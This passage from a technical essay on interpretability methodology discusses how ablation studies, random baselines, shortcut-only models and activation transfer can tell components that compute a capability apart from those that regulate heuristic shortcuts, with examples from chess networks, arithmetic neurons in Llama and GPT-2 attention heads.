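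The commenter also suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, puzzles in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate, reasoning that a general algorithm would adapt to them more easily than stored patterns would. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of abilities closer to pattern recognition, so it is unclear whether the two would have predicted different results.

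A wrong move does not prove that look-ahead is absent. According to the subtitle of *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, "learned priors override look-ahead" in this network. A prior here is a preference for certain moves before any search. If so, Leela could represent a winning line and still play a different move, much as the heuristic in the first toy model can outweigh a computation that is still running.

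In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained another chess network, with 270 million parameters. It consistently chose valid moves in positions very unlike its training data and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. In variants such as Chess960, which randomises where the pieces start, it adapted its strategy to some extent but was weaker than programs that search explicitly. The network's grasp of the rules seems to generalise better than its strategy.

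### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

In chess, the dispute is whether Leela does more than apply heuristics. Research on arithmetic suggests that models may use only heuristics, and that these can still combine to produce the right answer.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how four language models complete short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". It focused on Llama 3 8B, which treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP layers in the model's second half produce the answer. For each of the four arithmetic operations, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

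Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to whether a number is even, to particular digits, or to a remainder after division. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such heuristic. They chose the types of heuristic after looking at activation patterns, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

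An invented example shows how rough rules can combine to pick out an exact answer. Suppose three heuristics score the numbers from 0 to 999 as possible answers to 226 − 68. One adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and the third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only the correct answer, 158, gets all three points.

| Heuristic removed | Numbers tied for first place | Chance of choosing 158 |
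|---|---|---|
| None | 158 | 100% |
| Range | 34 numbers, from 8 to 998 | 3% |
| Last digit | 10 numbers, from 152 to 179 | 10% |
| Remainder | 158, 168 and 178 | 33% |

If all answers are equally likely, choosing one of 1,000 requires about 10 bits. The three heuristics supply roughly 5.0, 3.3 and 1.6 of those bits. Each therefore implements part of the capability, and there is no separate computation to recover by removing them. In the first toy model, by contrast, the heuristic opposed a complete computation, and removing the heuristic did no harm.

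The ablations in Llama 3 fit this account. When Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons for one type of heuristic, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. Accuracy generally fell less on sums the heuristic didn't apply to. The model still got many answers right, partly because other heuristics supported the same answers. In a second test, they removed neurons for the heuristics that applied to each sum. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for heuristics that didn't apply.

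On average, more heuristics applied to the sums the model got wrong than to the sums it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of applicable heuristics. But the heuristics that applied to the sums it got wrong added slightly less in total to the right answer's score.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined versions of Pythia 6.9B saved at different points in training. From the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. They conclude on the project's website that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely. The ablation result is good evidence against an independent algorithm that can take over when the heuristics are missing, but weaker evidence against an algorithm that uses the same neurons, because removing the heuristics would disable that algorithm too, as seems to happen in BERT.

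Whether a combination of ranges and remainders counts as an algorithm depends partly on how "algorithm" is defined. It is not the procedure children learn at school, which works through the digits one at a time. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the school procedure requires separate digits, so models that give each digit its own token might work differently. In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng and colleagues similarly argue that for multiplication, language models first learn shortcuts that depend on few tokens and then add more complex ones, without learning the multiplication algorithm.

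### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

If these neurons implement arithmetic and don't just complete one kind of prompt, the model should also use them when the same problem appears in another form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama 3 models with problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code.

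They ranked the neurons separately for each format and took those near the top of all three lists. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this gave 784 shared neurons for addition. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons preserved most of the performance on addition and subtraction, though multiplication and division needed larger sets.

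This shows sufficiency only within a limited part of the model. Naganna and colleagues replaced the other MLP neurons in the later layers but left all the attention heads and earlier layers intact. Those parts still had to read the problem, find the numbers and identify the operation.

Naganna and colleagues next took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. On symbolic problems, this corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. They conclude that most of these failures come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

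The result shows that the shared neurons carry the answer and that the rest of the model can use it in another format. But activations from a solved problem may already contain the answer, so copying them could correct the output even if the model had computed the answer differently in each format. A useful control would copy activations from a different problem and check whether the model gives that problem's answer. Naganna and colleagues describe a control with different numbers but discuss only the results for matching numbers and random neurons.

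They also checked whether each shared neuron followed the same heuristics in all three formats. On average, the labels matched exactly for 30.6% of neurons, far above chance. Many other neurons had partly matching labels, but the neurons' roles are evidently not identical across formats.

Scores also vary with the format of the problem: the 8-billion-parameter model solved 75.4% of the multiplications written in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in words. If an ablation lowered only the score on word problems, it might have removed a component that helps the model read the problem and left the neurons that produce the answer intact. Researchers who claim that a component implements multiplication therefore have to specify which formats the claim covers.

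### Specifying the capability

Before deciding whether a component implements K or modulates something else, a researcher has to specify K in three respects.

| What to specify | Look-ahead in chess | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Input range | Forced lines in selected puzzles, or chess positions in general | Numbers up to 999, or numbers of any length |
| Generalisation | Unfamiliar combinations of threats, composed problems, new starting positions | New pairs of numbers, word problems, code |
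| Intermediate results | The opponent's reply, the player's next move and its consequences | Digits and amounts borrowed, or ranges and remainders |

Whether a heuristic counts as a shortcut depends on the input range. A set of range and remainder rules that covers every subtraction up to 999 has no conflict inputs within that range, so it meets the definition of a capability there. The same rules would fail on larger numbers they don't cover, so they are a shortcut if K is subtraction of numbers of any length.

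The claim has to include generalisation to new cases, because many different procedures could produce the same results on a finite set of familiar examples. For the knight sacrifice, the claim might be that Leela rejects the move whenever a black piece can block the checkmate, including in positions that were not in its training data. Both sides of the chess dispute could test this without first agreeing on whether pattern recognition and look-ahead are separate categories.

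Procedures that give the same answers can be told apart by their intermediate results. To add 27 and 15 by the school method, you write 2 and carry 1. Replacing the carry with 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32. A model that instead combines ranges and remainders might have no carry to replace.

A claim that Leela works through a line move by move would also have to account for the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues did not find the reply's square especially important, even when it differed from the first move's square. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. Cruz found information about replies using probes, but patching showed no significant direct role for it.

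A component's role can depend on how the capability K is specified. Suppose a component lowers the score of the knight sacrifice when it detects that Black's bishop can block the rook. If K is telling sound sacrifices from unsound ones, the component implements part of K, like the answer-dependent gate, because its activation tracks whether the sacrifice works. But if K is calculating the line move by move, the component might only be a learned exception that corrects the result of another pattern.

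A capability that consists entirely of heuristics may still need modulators. In the subtraction example, suppose the range heuristic also gives 165, the middle of its range, a bonus of 2.5 points, and a damper always reduces that bonus to 1.5. Then 158 wins by 3 points to 2.5, but if the damper is removed, 165 wins by 3.5 to 3. Removing the damper makes this answer wrong, as removing one of the three heuristics probably would. But the damper acts the same way in every subtraction, so it carries no information about which answer is right.

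## Null models and control ablations

To interpret a fall in the score after an ablation, a researcher needs to know how far the score would have fallen for reasons other than the loss of the claimed mechanism. A control ablation removes something else for comparison, such as randomly chosen heads. A null model is a comparison case without the claimed mechanism, such as a network with the same architecture but random weights.

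Each comparison can rule out a different explanation for the damage. The last column of this table applies the comparisons to the first toy model's modulator, which suppresses a misleading heuristic by the same amount on every input.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests | Result for the modulator |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | Removing any heads does this much damage | Passes if removing most other parts does little |
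| Random heads from the same layers | Removing any heads in these layers does this much damage | Passes if its neighbours matter less |
| Another task | The component supports the model's processing in general | Passes if the heuristic affects only this task |
| Same architecture, random weights | The method finds such components in any network | Passes, since a random network has no learned heuristic to suppress |
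| A model or rule with only the shortcut | The score or the damage does not depend on the capability | Fails if the researcher compares margins |

A modulator can pass the first four comparisons because its effect is real, large and possibly specific to the task. Passing them would support the claim that the component matters, but none of them tests whether it computes the answer.

Comparison with a shortcut-only model, which lacks the computation (c = 0), can expose the modulator. Removing the modulator lowers the margin on conflict inputs from 0.7 to −2 in the full model and from −0.3 to −3 in the shortcut-only model. The margin falls by 2.7 in both, so the drop does not depend on whether the network can do the task. Accuracy would not show this, because it falls from 100% to 50% in the full model but stays at 50% in the shortcut-only model.

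### Random heads and heads from the same layers

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) applied several of these controls to GPT-2 small. The model had to complete a repeated sequence of four common words. For example, the right answer after "tree book rain door. tree book rain" is "door".

The first problem was that an existing program Huang checked did not ablate individual heads correctly. An attention layer in GPT-2 small places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, and a matrix called the output projection then mixes them into a single update to the residual stream. Removing a head means setting its section to zero before the mixing. The program zeroed a section after the mixing, so it deleted a slice of the combined update instead of one head's contribution.

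Suppose a layer has two heads that output the numbers a and b, and the projection turns these into an update with two numbers, a + b and a − b. Correctly removing the first head leaves b and −b. Setting the first number of the update to zero leaves 0 and a − b, which still contains the first head's output.

Across all 144 heads, the effects under the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A comparison with random heads might not have revealed the mistake, because zeroing some slices of the update will do more damage than zeroing others, even though the slices don't correspond to heads. Huang's code directly checks that the corrected ablation zeroes only the requested head's section.

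GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the sequences correctly, so accuracy could have hidden smaller effects. Huang therefore measured how much each ablation lowered the correct word's log probability, in nats.

Huang used half of the 200 sequences to find the five heads with the largest effects, then remeasured them on the other half. This split matters because choosing the highest of many noisy measurements favours heads whose errors happened to be positive. Suppose no head had any real effect and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The five highest of 144 measurements would still average about 0.2 nats, but the same heads would average about zero on new sequences.

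For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model. Huang then drew another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set, as in Xu's experiments on heads with particular attention patterns. The table shows the average effect of removing one head at a time, measured on the second half of the sequences.

| Heads | Average effect (nats) | Uncertainty or spread |
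|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random, whole model | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of sets) |
| Random, same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of sets) |

The intact model typically gave the right word a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the selected heads reduced this to about 29% on average, compared with about 42% for a random head.

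To test whether chance could explain the difference, Huang calculated a p-value:

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random sets and k is the number of them with an effect at least as large as that of the selected heads. None of the 1,000 random sets had an effect that large, so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The added 1s count the selected set as one more draw. If it were no different from a random set, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,001 sets, so its chance of ranking first would be 1 in 1,001. Without the added 1s, p would be zero, which a limited number of draws can't justify.

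The p-value makes this result look more informative than it is. The ranking of the heads was almost the same on both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. If the two rankings had been identical, the selected heads would have had the highest average effect of all 481 million possible sets of five, and hardly any random set could have matched them. Heads selected this way will outperform most random sets on almost any task where some heads reliably matter more than others, whatever those heads do.

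Huang does not claim that the five heads perform the copying. Three of them are in the first layer, and the usual copying mechanism needs heads in at least two layers, so these three can't complete it alone. Huang also used only zero ablation, so these heads may have supplied just a constant that later layers needed.

### Random circuits

Researchers can also compare a whole circuit with random circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested six circuits from earlier research. Two came from small transformers compiled from programs, so the true circuits were known in advance. The other four were the indirect-object and docstring circuits, an induction circuit, and a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

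They began with three strict tests. The two compiled circuits generally behaved as an ideal circuit should, but the other four did less well.

| Test | What an ideal circuit should do | Which of the four passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Score higher than the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs, so that neither is consistently better | None |
| Independence | Leave nothing behind when removed that still tracks the full model's score | Induction |
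| Minimality | Contain no connection that matters as little as one from a random added path | Induction and docstring |

Passing a test means only that Shi and colleagues found no significant evidence against the circuit. They did not measure how often their tests miss a real fault, and the two circuits that passed any test came from very small models.

The independence test would not distinguish the toy model's modulator from its computation. Removing either part leaves the margin higher on agreement inputs than on conflict inputs, so the rest of the model still tracks the full model's score. The test would reject either part as the complete circuit but would not show what that part does.

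Shi and colleagues also ran more lenient tests, each comparing a circuit with 100 random circuits. The indirect-object and later-year circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The docstring and induction circuits did better than random circuits containing 30% of the connections. These circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even though they fail the strict tests.

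Removing each circuit did significantly more damage than removing random connections from outside it. When the random connections came from anywhere in the model, this was no longer true of every circuit, possibly because a random set often includes part of the circuit. If every connection in the circuit is essential, removing a few of them does as much harm as removing them all.

In the indirect-object and later-year tasks, replacing only the circuit's signals with those from a corrupted prompt did more damage than replacing the whole model's signals. This did not happen with zero ablation. Replacing every signal amounts to running the model on the corrupted prompt, but replacing only the circuit's signals mixes signals from two prompts, and this mixture may do extra damage. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

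### Other tasks

Ablating a component can also damage one task because the model needs that component for almost everything. To check for this, Huang measured the effect of the five selected heads on sums such as "7+5=" and subtracted it from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets. The p-value was 0.078, so about 77 of the 1,000 random sets had a difference at least as large.

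Huang had also planned a single larger run with 500 examples per task, to be reported whatever the outcome. In that run, the difference between copying and arithmetic shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274, but ablating the heads still affected copying much more than ablating random heads did. So in GPT-2 small, the heads clearly matter for copying, but there is no reliable evidence that they matter more for copying than for arithmetic. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the difference was larger, at 0.492 nats, with a p-value of 0.001.

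Arithmetic was a weak comparison because GPT-2 small got none of the sums right. In the first run, removing the selected heads still lowered the log probability of the correct sum by about 0.27 nats, which suggests some general disruption. But this result can't show whether the heads support another task that the model can do.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made a broader comparison across five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic, indirect objects and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each component affected the answer and kept the top 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its examples.

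They then zeroed each circuit on 200 new examples. As a control, they removed the same number of attention heads and MLP layers, chosen at random from outside the circuit. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the random components, but for logic there was little difference.

The comparison with other tasks was less favourable. For each task, Li and Subramani took the damage from removing its own circuit and subtracted the average damage from removing the other tasks' circuits. They did this with two methods for estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP, and repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons.

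| Parts of the model | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit, EAP-IG | Extra damage, RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 0.7 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 29.4 percentage points | 26.8 percentage points |

Ablating circuits made of heads and MLP layers damaged other tasks almost as much as the circuits' own tasks. Using only random components as a control would not have revealed this. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

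The circuits for different tasks shared many components. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two tasks shared an average of 56% of their combined components. The circuits that the two methods found for a single task overlapped less, at 23%. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, including 14 MLP layers and an attention head that attends mainly to the start of the text.

Neuron circuits were more specific but varied from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit belonged to the circuit for the whole task. Removing task-specific neurons also did not always have an effect. Accuracy on the indirect-object task stayed the same after its neurons were removed.

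Li and Subramani acknowledge an objection to treating shared components as a failure. A model may solve many tasks with the same operation, such as finding a relevant word earlier in the text. A component that performs this operation would implement part of each of those tasks and still fail a test of specificity. A modulator could pass the same test if its heuristic affects only one task.

### Networks with random weights

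In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. The analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. With a 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 places would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem and proposes running the whole method on networks with random weights as a check. The p-value is again (k + 1)/(B + 1), but B is now the number of random networks and k is the number of those whose result is at least as good as the trained network's.

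The paper demonstrates this with probes on every layer of BERT. All of them predicted whether a film review was positive better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than their counterparts in the random versions. The look-ahead probe in the chess network passed a similar comparison.

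These experiments don't show how often an ablation study would fail the same test. Task accuracy is a poor measure for applying the test to ablation, because a random network usually can't do the task even before ablation. The comparison needs a measure that makes sense for any network, such as how well a circuit reproduces the output of the network that contains it. If a search finds circuits in random networks that are equally small and match their network's output equally well, finding one in the trained network is not evidence of a learned mechanism. The paper cites Méloux and colleagues, who searched toy models exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations, even for random networks.

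A fully random network may be too weak a baseline. One of the paper's experiments kept the trained embeddings of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and randomised only the later layers. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates, and a probe after the random layers explained about 38%. Comparing the trained model with a completely random network would have attributed information already in the embeddings to the trained layers.

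Which control is fair depends on the claim. Randomising one block of layers tests whether the method depends on what that block learned. Shuffling the labels tests whether the method finds patterns even when the labels are meaningless. Using a partly trained version of the network tests whether a result was present before the network learned the task. For claims that a circuit modulates heuristics, a partly trained network is often the best control because it may already have those heuristics.

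Even a fair random comparison can't choose between explanations that predict the same measurements. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Setting the components outside a proposed circuit to 0 gives these results:

| Proposed circuit | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
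|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Three of the circuits match the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest still leaves a tie between the circuit containing only A and the one containing only B. Testing more inputs can't resolve this, but a different intervention can. If a researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B would output 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both remains.

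Removing the toy model's modulator lowers accuracy on a balanced test as much as removing its computation, so a researcher who measures only that accuracy can't tell which component computes the answer. Testing more inputs would give a more precise estimate of the drop, and comparing it with random networks would show that it is unusual, but neither would distinguish the two components.

### Models and rules that have only the shortcut

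Researchers can sometimes calculate what a shortcut would score by itself. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained transformers with 26 million parameters on artificial documents that repeatedly assign one value to a fact and later assign it a new value once. After some unrelated statements, the transformer must give the latest value.

One shortcut is to copy the value at a fixed distance from the end, regardless of which fact the question is about. If the right answer is equally likely to be at any of three distances, this shortcut is right one-third of the time. Two models that never learned the task had accuracies of 32.6% and 32.5%, close to that rate.

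All 75 models in the main experiment ended with at least 99.9% accuracy, so they can't have been relying on this shortcut alone. But their accuracy doesn't show which rule they used instead, because the latest value for a fact in these documents was always also the rarest. A model could choose either the latest or the rarest value and be right every time.

To tell these rules apart, Liao and Liang edited the input. If the values for a fact were "red, red, red, blue", the edit changed them to "red, blue, blue, blue". The right answer is still "blue", but "red" is now the rarer value. The edit should raise the score of "red" relative to "blue" if the model prefers rare values, and lower it if the model prefers repeated ones.

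Partly trained models provided a natural null. A separate test measured whether they could match a fact to its earlier values, which the positional shortcut can't do. Before the models had learned this, the edit often produced a strong and consistent response. In 32 of the 75 training runs, the score of the old value ("red") rose in fewer than 20% of documents at the last measurement before the retrieval circuit formed, and in 22 of those runs it rose in fewer than 5%. The models appeared to prefer repeated values for a fact before they had learned to retrieve that fact's values.

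Liao and Liang also trained five models on documents that gave the old value only twice. Four never formed the retrieval circuit. Three of those four had learned the positional shortcut and still gave confident readings, with the old value's score rising in only 1% to 5% of documents.

Arbitrary disturbance doesn't seem to explain these readings. In the fully trained models of the main experiment, a similar edit to an unrelated fact changed the measurement by at most 0.015 nats, and one model showed almost no average response early in training. The readings may instead occur because the positional shortcut sometimes reads a word that the edit changed. If the word at the fixed distance changes from "red" to "blue", the output shifts towards "blue". Liao and Liang could not test this because they did not know which distance each model used.

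This intervention changed the input rather than removing a component, so it does not test ablation directly. But it shows that an intervention can have a real, consistent effect that a researcher would misinterpret without knowing whether the capability exists.

Checking that the capability exists is not always enough. In one run, the retrieval circuit had formed by step 5,000, but at step 10,000 the response to the edit still suggested a preference for repeated values. By step 12,000, it suggested a preference for rare values. Accuracy was 100% throughout, and the change was not visible in the training loss.

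The results also varied between models that differed only in the random seed for training. With one combination of settings, the old value's score rose in 9.8% of documents for one model, 47.7% for another and 97.7% for a third. The first and third results were in opposite directions, with p-values of about 10⁻⁵⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ respectively. These p-values account for chance in the choice of documents but not in training. A claim about what a kind of training produces therefore needs evidence from more than one network, though a claim about one particular network may not.

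### The cost of controls

Some of these controls need little computation. Huang calculated the effects of all the random sets from the 144 single-head effects, without running the model again, and the main experiment took less than 200 seconds on a laptop-class processor without a graphics card. However, this works only for averages of single-head effects. To measure the effect of ablating five heads together, a researcher has to run the model again for each set, and the result can differ greatly from the average when heads back each other up.

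*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar case for random networks, which usually require no retraining. Twenty of them can give a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048. But a researcher who tests each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/144 for each head, which requires at least 2,879 random comparisons.

The paper argues that better interpretability methods would not remove the need for these controls, because many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are themselves statistical controls. It exempts exploratory work from the full procedure, since researchers at that stage are still looking for hypotheses to test.

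Shortcut-only models are the hardest to obtain. Liao and Liang could train dozens of small networks and knew exactly which rules fitted the data, but retraining a large language model without one capability is rarely practical. Saved versions from earlier in training are an easier substitute if the developer has kept them, though they may differ from the final model in many other ways. A written rule takes little effort and shows what score the shortcut would get on each input, so it can test whether the score requires the capability. But because the rule has no components to remove, it can't test whether an ablation damaged the capability.

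## Tests that separate computing an answer from regulating a shortcut

A researcher can separate the two roles within one network, even without a shortcut-only model for comparison, by using inputs on which the two roles would produce different results. In the first toy model, the margin is M = c + s·h·(1 − g), where the computation c is 1, the heuristic h is 3, and the modulator g, which suppresses the heuristic, is 0.9.

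| Intervention | Neutral inputs | Agreement inputs | Conflict inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Remove the modulator | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Remove the computation | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Remove the heuristic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the modulator and the heuristic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the computation and the heuristic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Errors on conflict inputs don't show whether a circuit computes the answer or regulates a shortcut, because the model gives the heuristic's answer after either kind of circuit is removed. In the entailment example, errors that follow the word-overlap rule could mean that the ablated circuit had been suppressing the rule, or that it had been computing the correct answer, which competed with the rule's answer.

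The size of the error doesn't help much either. Removing the modulator causes the larger error here, but with c = 2 and g = 0.5, removing the computation does. The conflict margin then falls from 0.5 to −1 without the modulator and to −1.5 without the computation.

### Neutral and agreement inputs

On neutral inputs, removing the modulator leaves the margin at 1, while removing the computation reduces it to 0. This test assumes that no shortcut affects the model's answers on these inputs. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor gave money to the judge", and the word-overlap rule doesn't apply because the second sentence contains new words. But the model might also have learned to answer "no" whenever the second sentence contains words missing from the first. If the component suppresses that rule too, removing it will cause errors on this pair, and the component will look like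 the computation.

If an ablation removes a model's only source of evidence, the model should perform near chance, with no strong preference for either answer. If it answers "no" almost every time, it is probably using another rule or a default answer.

The test also requires the intact model to do well on neutral inputs. The answer-dependent gate described earlier solves the task by determining when to reverse a heuristic, so the model's margin on neutral inputs is 0 with or without the gate. This unchanged margin would wrongly suggest that the gate only modulates the heuristic. Backup components can cause the same mistake by replacing a lost computation, so it is safer to remove any suspected backups as well.

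The two ablations also differ on agreement inputs, where removing the modulator raises the margin from 1.3 to 4 and removing the computation lowers it to 0.3. Accuracy stays at 100% in both cases, so only the margin shows the difference.

This test assumes that the modulator weakens the heuristic. Suppose instead that an amplifier doubles a heuristic's strength from 0.3 to 0.6. Removing the amplifier lowers the agreement margin from 1.6 to 1.3 but raises the conflict margin from 0.4 to 0.7, whereas removing the computation would lower both. The agreement margin alone can't distinguish the two, so researchers need both kinds of input and must know which answer the heuristic favours on each.

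### Removing the heuristic as well

A double ablation removes both the heuristic and the component under study, much like the second operation in the Sprague effect. For neural networks, the argument for this test rests on the toy model's arithmetic, in which the margin recovers to 1 if the component modulates the heuristic but only to 0 if it computes the answer.

The most useful comparison is between removing the heuristic alone and removing it together with the component. Once the heuristic is gone, a modulator has nothing to act on, so removing the modulator too changes nothing, but removing a component that computes the answer still lowers the score by a full point. This shows whether the component matters apart from the heuristic, whereas recovery alone could come from another shortcut, as in the film-review model.

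The test depends on finding the heuristic and removing it without damaging the computation. That may be impossible in a network like BERT, where the correction seems to use the shortcut's output. Removing the heuristic alone first is a sensible precaution. If performance on neutral or conflict inputs falls, the heuristic and the computation are not separate enough for the double ablation to be informative.

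Partial removal can also give a false negative. After removing the modulator and a fraction r of the heuristic, the conflict margin is

1 − 3(1 − r)

The margin is positive only if r, the fraction of the heuristic removed, is greater than two-thirds. Removing half of the heuristic leaves a margin of −0.5, so the model still fails even though its computation is intact. In Laya, the model that chose options by name, removing the 40 heads that most supported the shortcut still left a shortcut rate above 40%.

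A false positive is possible when every conflict input has the same right answer. If that answer is always "no", removing any component that favours "yes" will look like a recovery. Including conflict inputs with different right answers helps, as does comparing the result with that of removing random components together with the modulator.

Sometimes researchers can remove the heuristic more easily by editing the input. In a film review, replacing an actor's misleading name with an unfamiliar one removes the cue and leaves the network intact. Researchers must know that the name is the cue, but not which heads process it.

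### Moving a component's state into another prompt

Cross-prompt transfer tests what information a component carries, even when nobody knows which heuristics the model uses. The researcher copies the component's activation from a source prompt into a target prompt with a different correct answer. If the component implements the capability, the copied activation should carry content from the source prompt into the target run.

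To apply this to the toy model, let the answers be A and B. Let a be +1 when A is right and −1 when B is right, and let v be the heuristic's vote on the same scale, or 0 if it has none. Then

score of A − score of B = c·a + h·v·(1 − g)

On a neutral prompt whose answer is A, the difference is 1. Copying in the computation from a prompt whose answer is B changes it to −1, so the model answers B. If the heuristic also favors A, the same copy lowers the difference from 1.3 to −0.7, and the answer still changes to B. Copying the modulator has no effect because its value is 0.9 on both prompts.

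The heads behind off-by-one addition passed a test of this kind when their outputs made the next number up more likely in a prompt without any addition. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested more systematically whether other evidence about a head predicts such a result. The study used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The problems covered arithmetic, number comparisons, digit properties, dates, and clock times, and each type included opposite requests, such as finding the largest or the smallest number.

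There were four steps:

1. Zero each attention head and look for heads whose removal harms one family more than any other.
2. Train a simple classifier to identify the kind of problem from the selected heads' outputs.
3. Ablate a head, then restore its own output only at the prompt's tokens or only at the answer's tokens.
4. Copy the head's output from a prompt that requests one operation into a prompt that requests the opposite one.

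The search for important heads also included factual questions as a comparison, which brought the total to 18 combinations of model and family. It found a set of five heads with a clearly selective effect in 13 of them. From such sets, the classifier identified the family with 76% to 93% accuracy. Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly eight of the 15 combinations that involved computation.

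In the transfer test, the two prompts had the same format and items. If a head carries the instruction to choose the largest number, copying its activation into a prompt with the instruction to choose the smallest should make the model choose the largest. The copied activation also contains other information about the source prompt, so Quirke used matched controls. These included source prompts with the same operation as the target in different words, and source prompts with the same answer but a different operation. To count as a real transfer, the effect must be larger than in these controls and must change which answer ranks first.

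The table shows the six individual heads that did well in the restoration test at the prompt's tokens. The last column gives the change in the log probability of the answer that the source's operation would produce.

| Model and family | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt's tokens | Effect of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209, compared with +1.338 for a control |
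| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | L8H1 | 95% | Similar to the controls |

None of the six transferred its operation. Two sets of five Mistral heads, each containing one of the heads in the table, failed too.

In Qwen, the head L0H0 apparently carried general information about the prompt it was copied from. Copying it from a prompt about adding time into one about subtracting time made the addition answer much more likely, which would have looked like a success without the controls. But copying it from a prompt with the same operation as the target had an even larger effect, and unrelated wrong answers also became more likely.

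A modulator could produce all of these results. Suppose a head suppresses a heuristic on all clock problems and is inactive on other problems. Removing it would harm performance on clock problems, its activity would distinguish them from other problems, and restoring it would repair the damage. It could not transfer addition or subtraction, because its state would be the same for both.

In one Mistral result, the classifier recognised comparison problems from the five selected heads 91% of the time, but it identified the particular comparison from the leading head, L8H1, only 4% of the time. The first figure is good evidence that the five heads carried information about the type of problem, but the classifier provided no evidence that L8H1 carried the operation.

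Quirke also looked for a transferable operation outside individual heads. In Qwen, a direction in the residual stream distinguished addition from subtraction in problems such as (a + b) × c. Adding this direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, though the 95% confidence interval still allows a true rate of up to 10.9%. Problems of the form (a + b) + c gave the same result. In the multiplication problems, the intervention hardly affected the model in one of the two ways, which makes that half of the test weaker.

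### Why a failed transfer doesn't prove modulation

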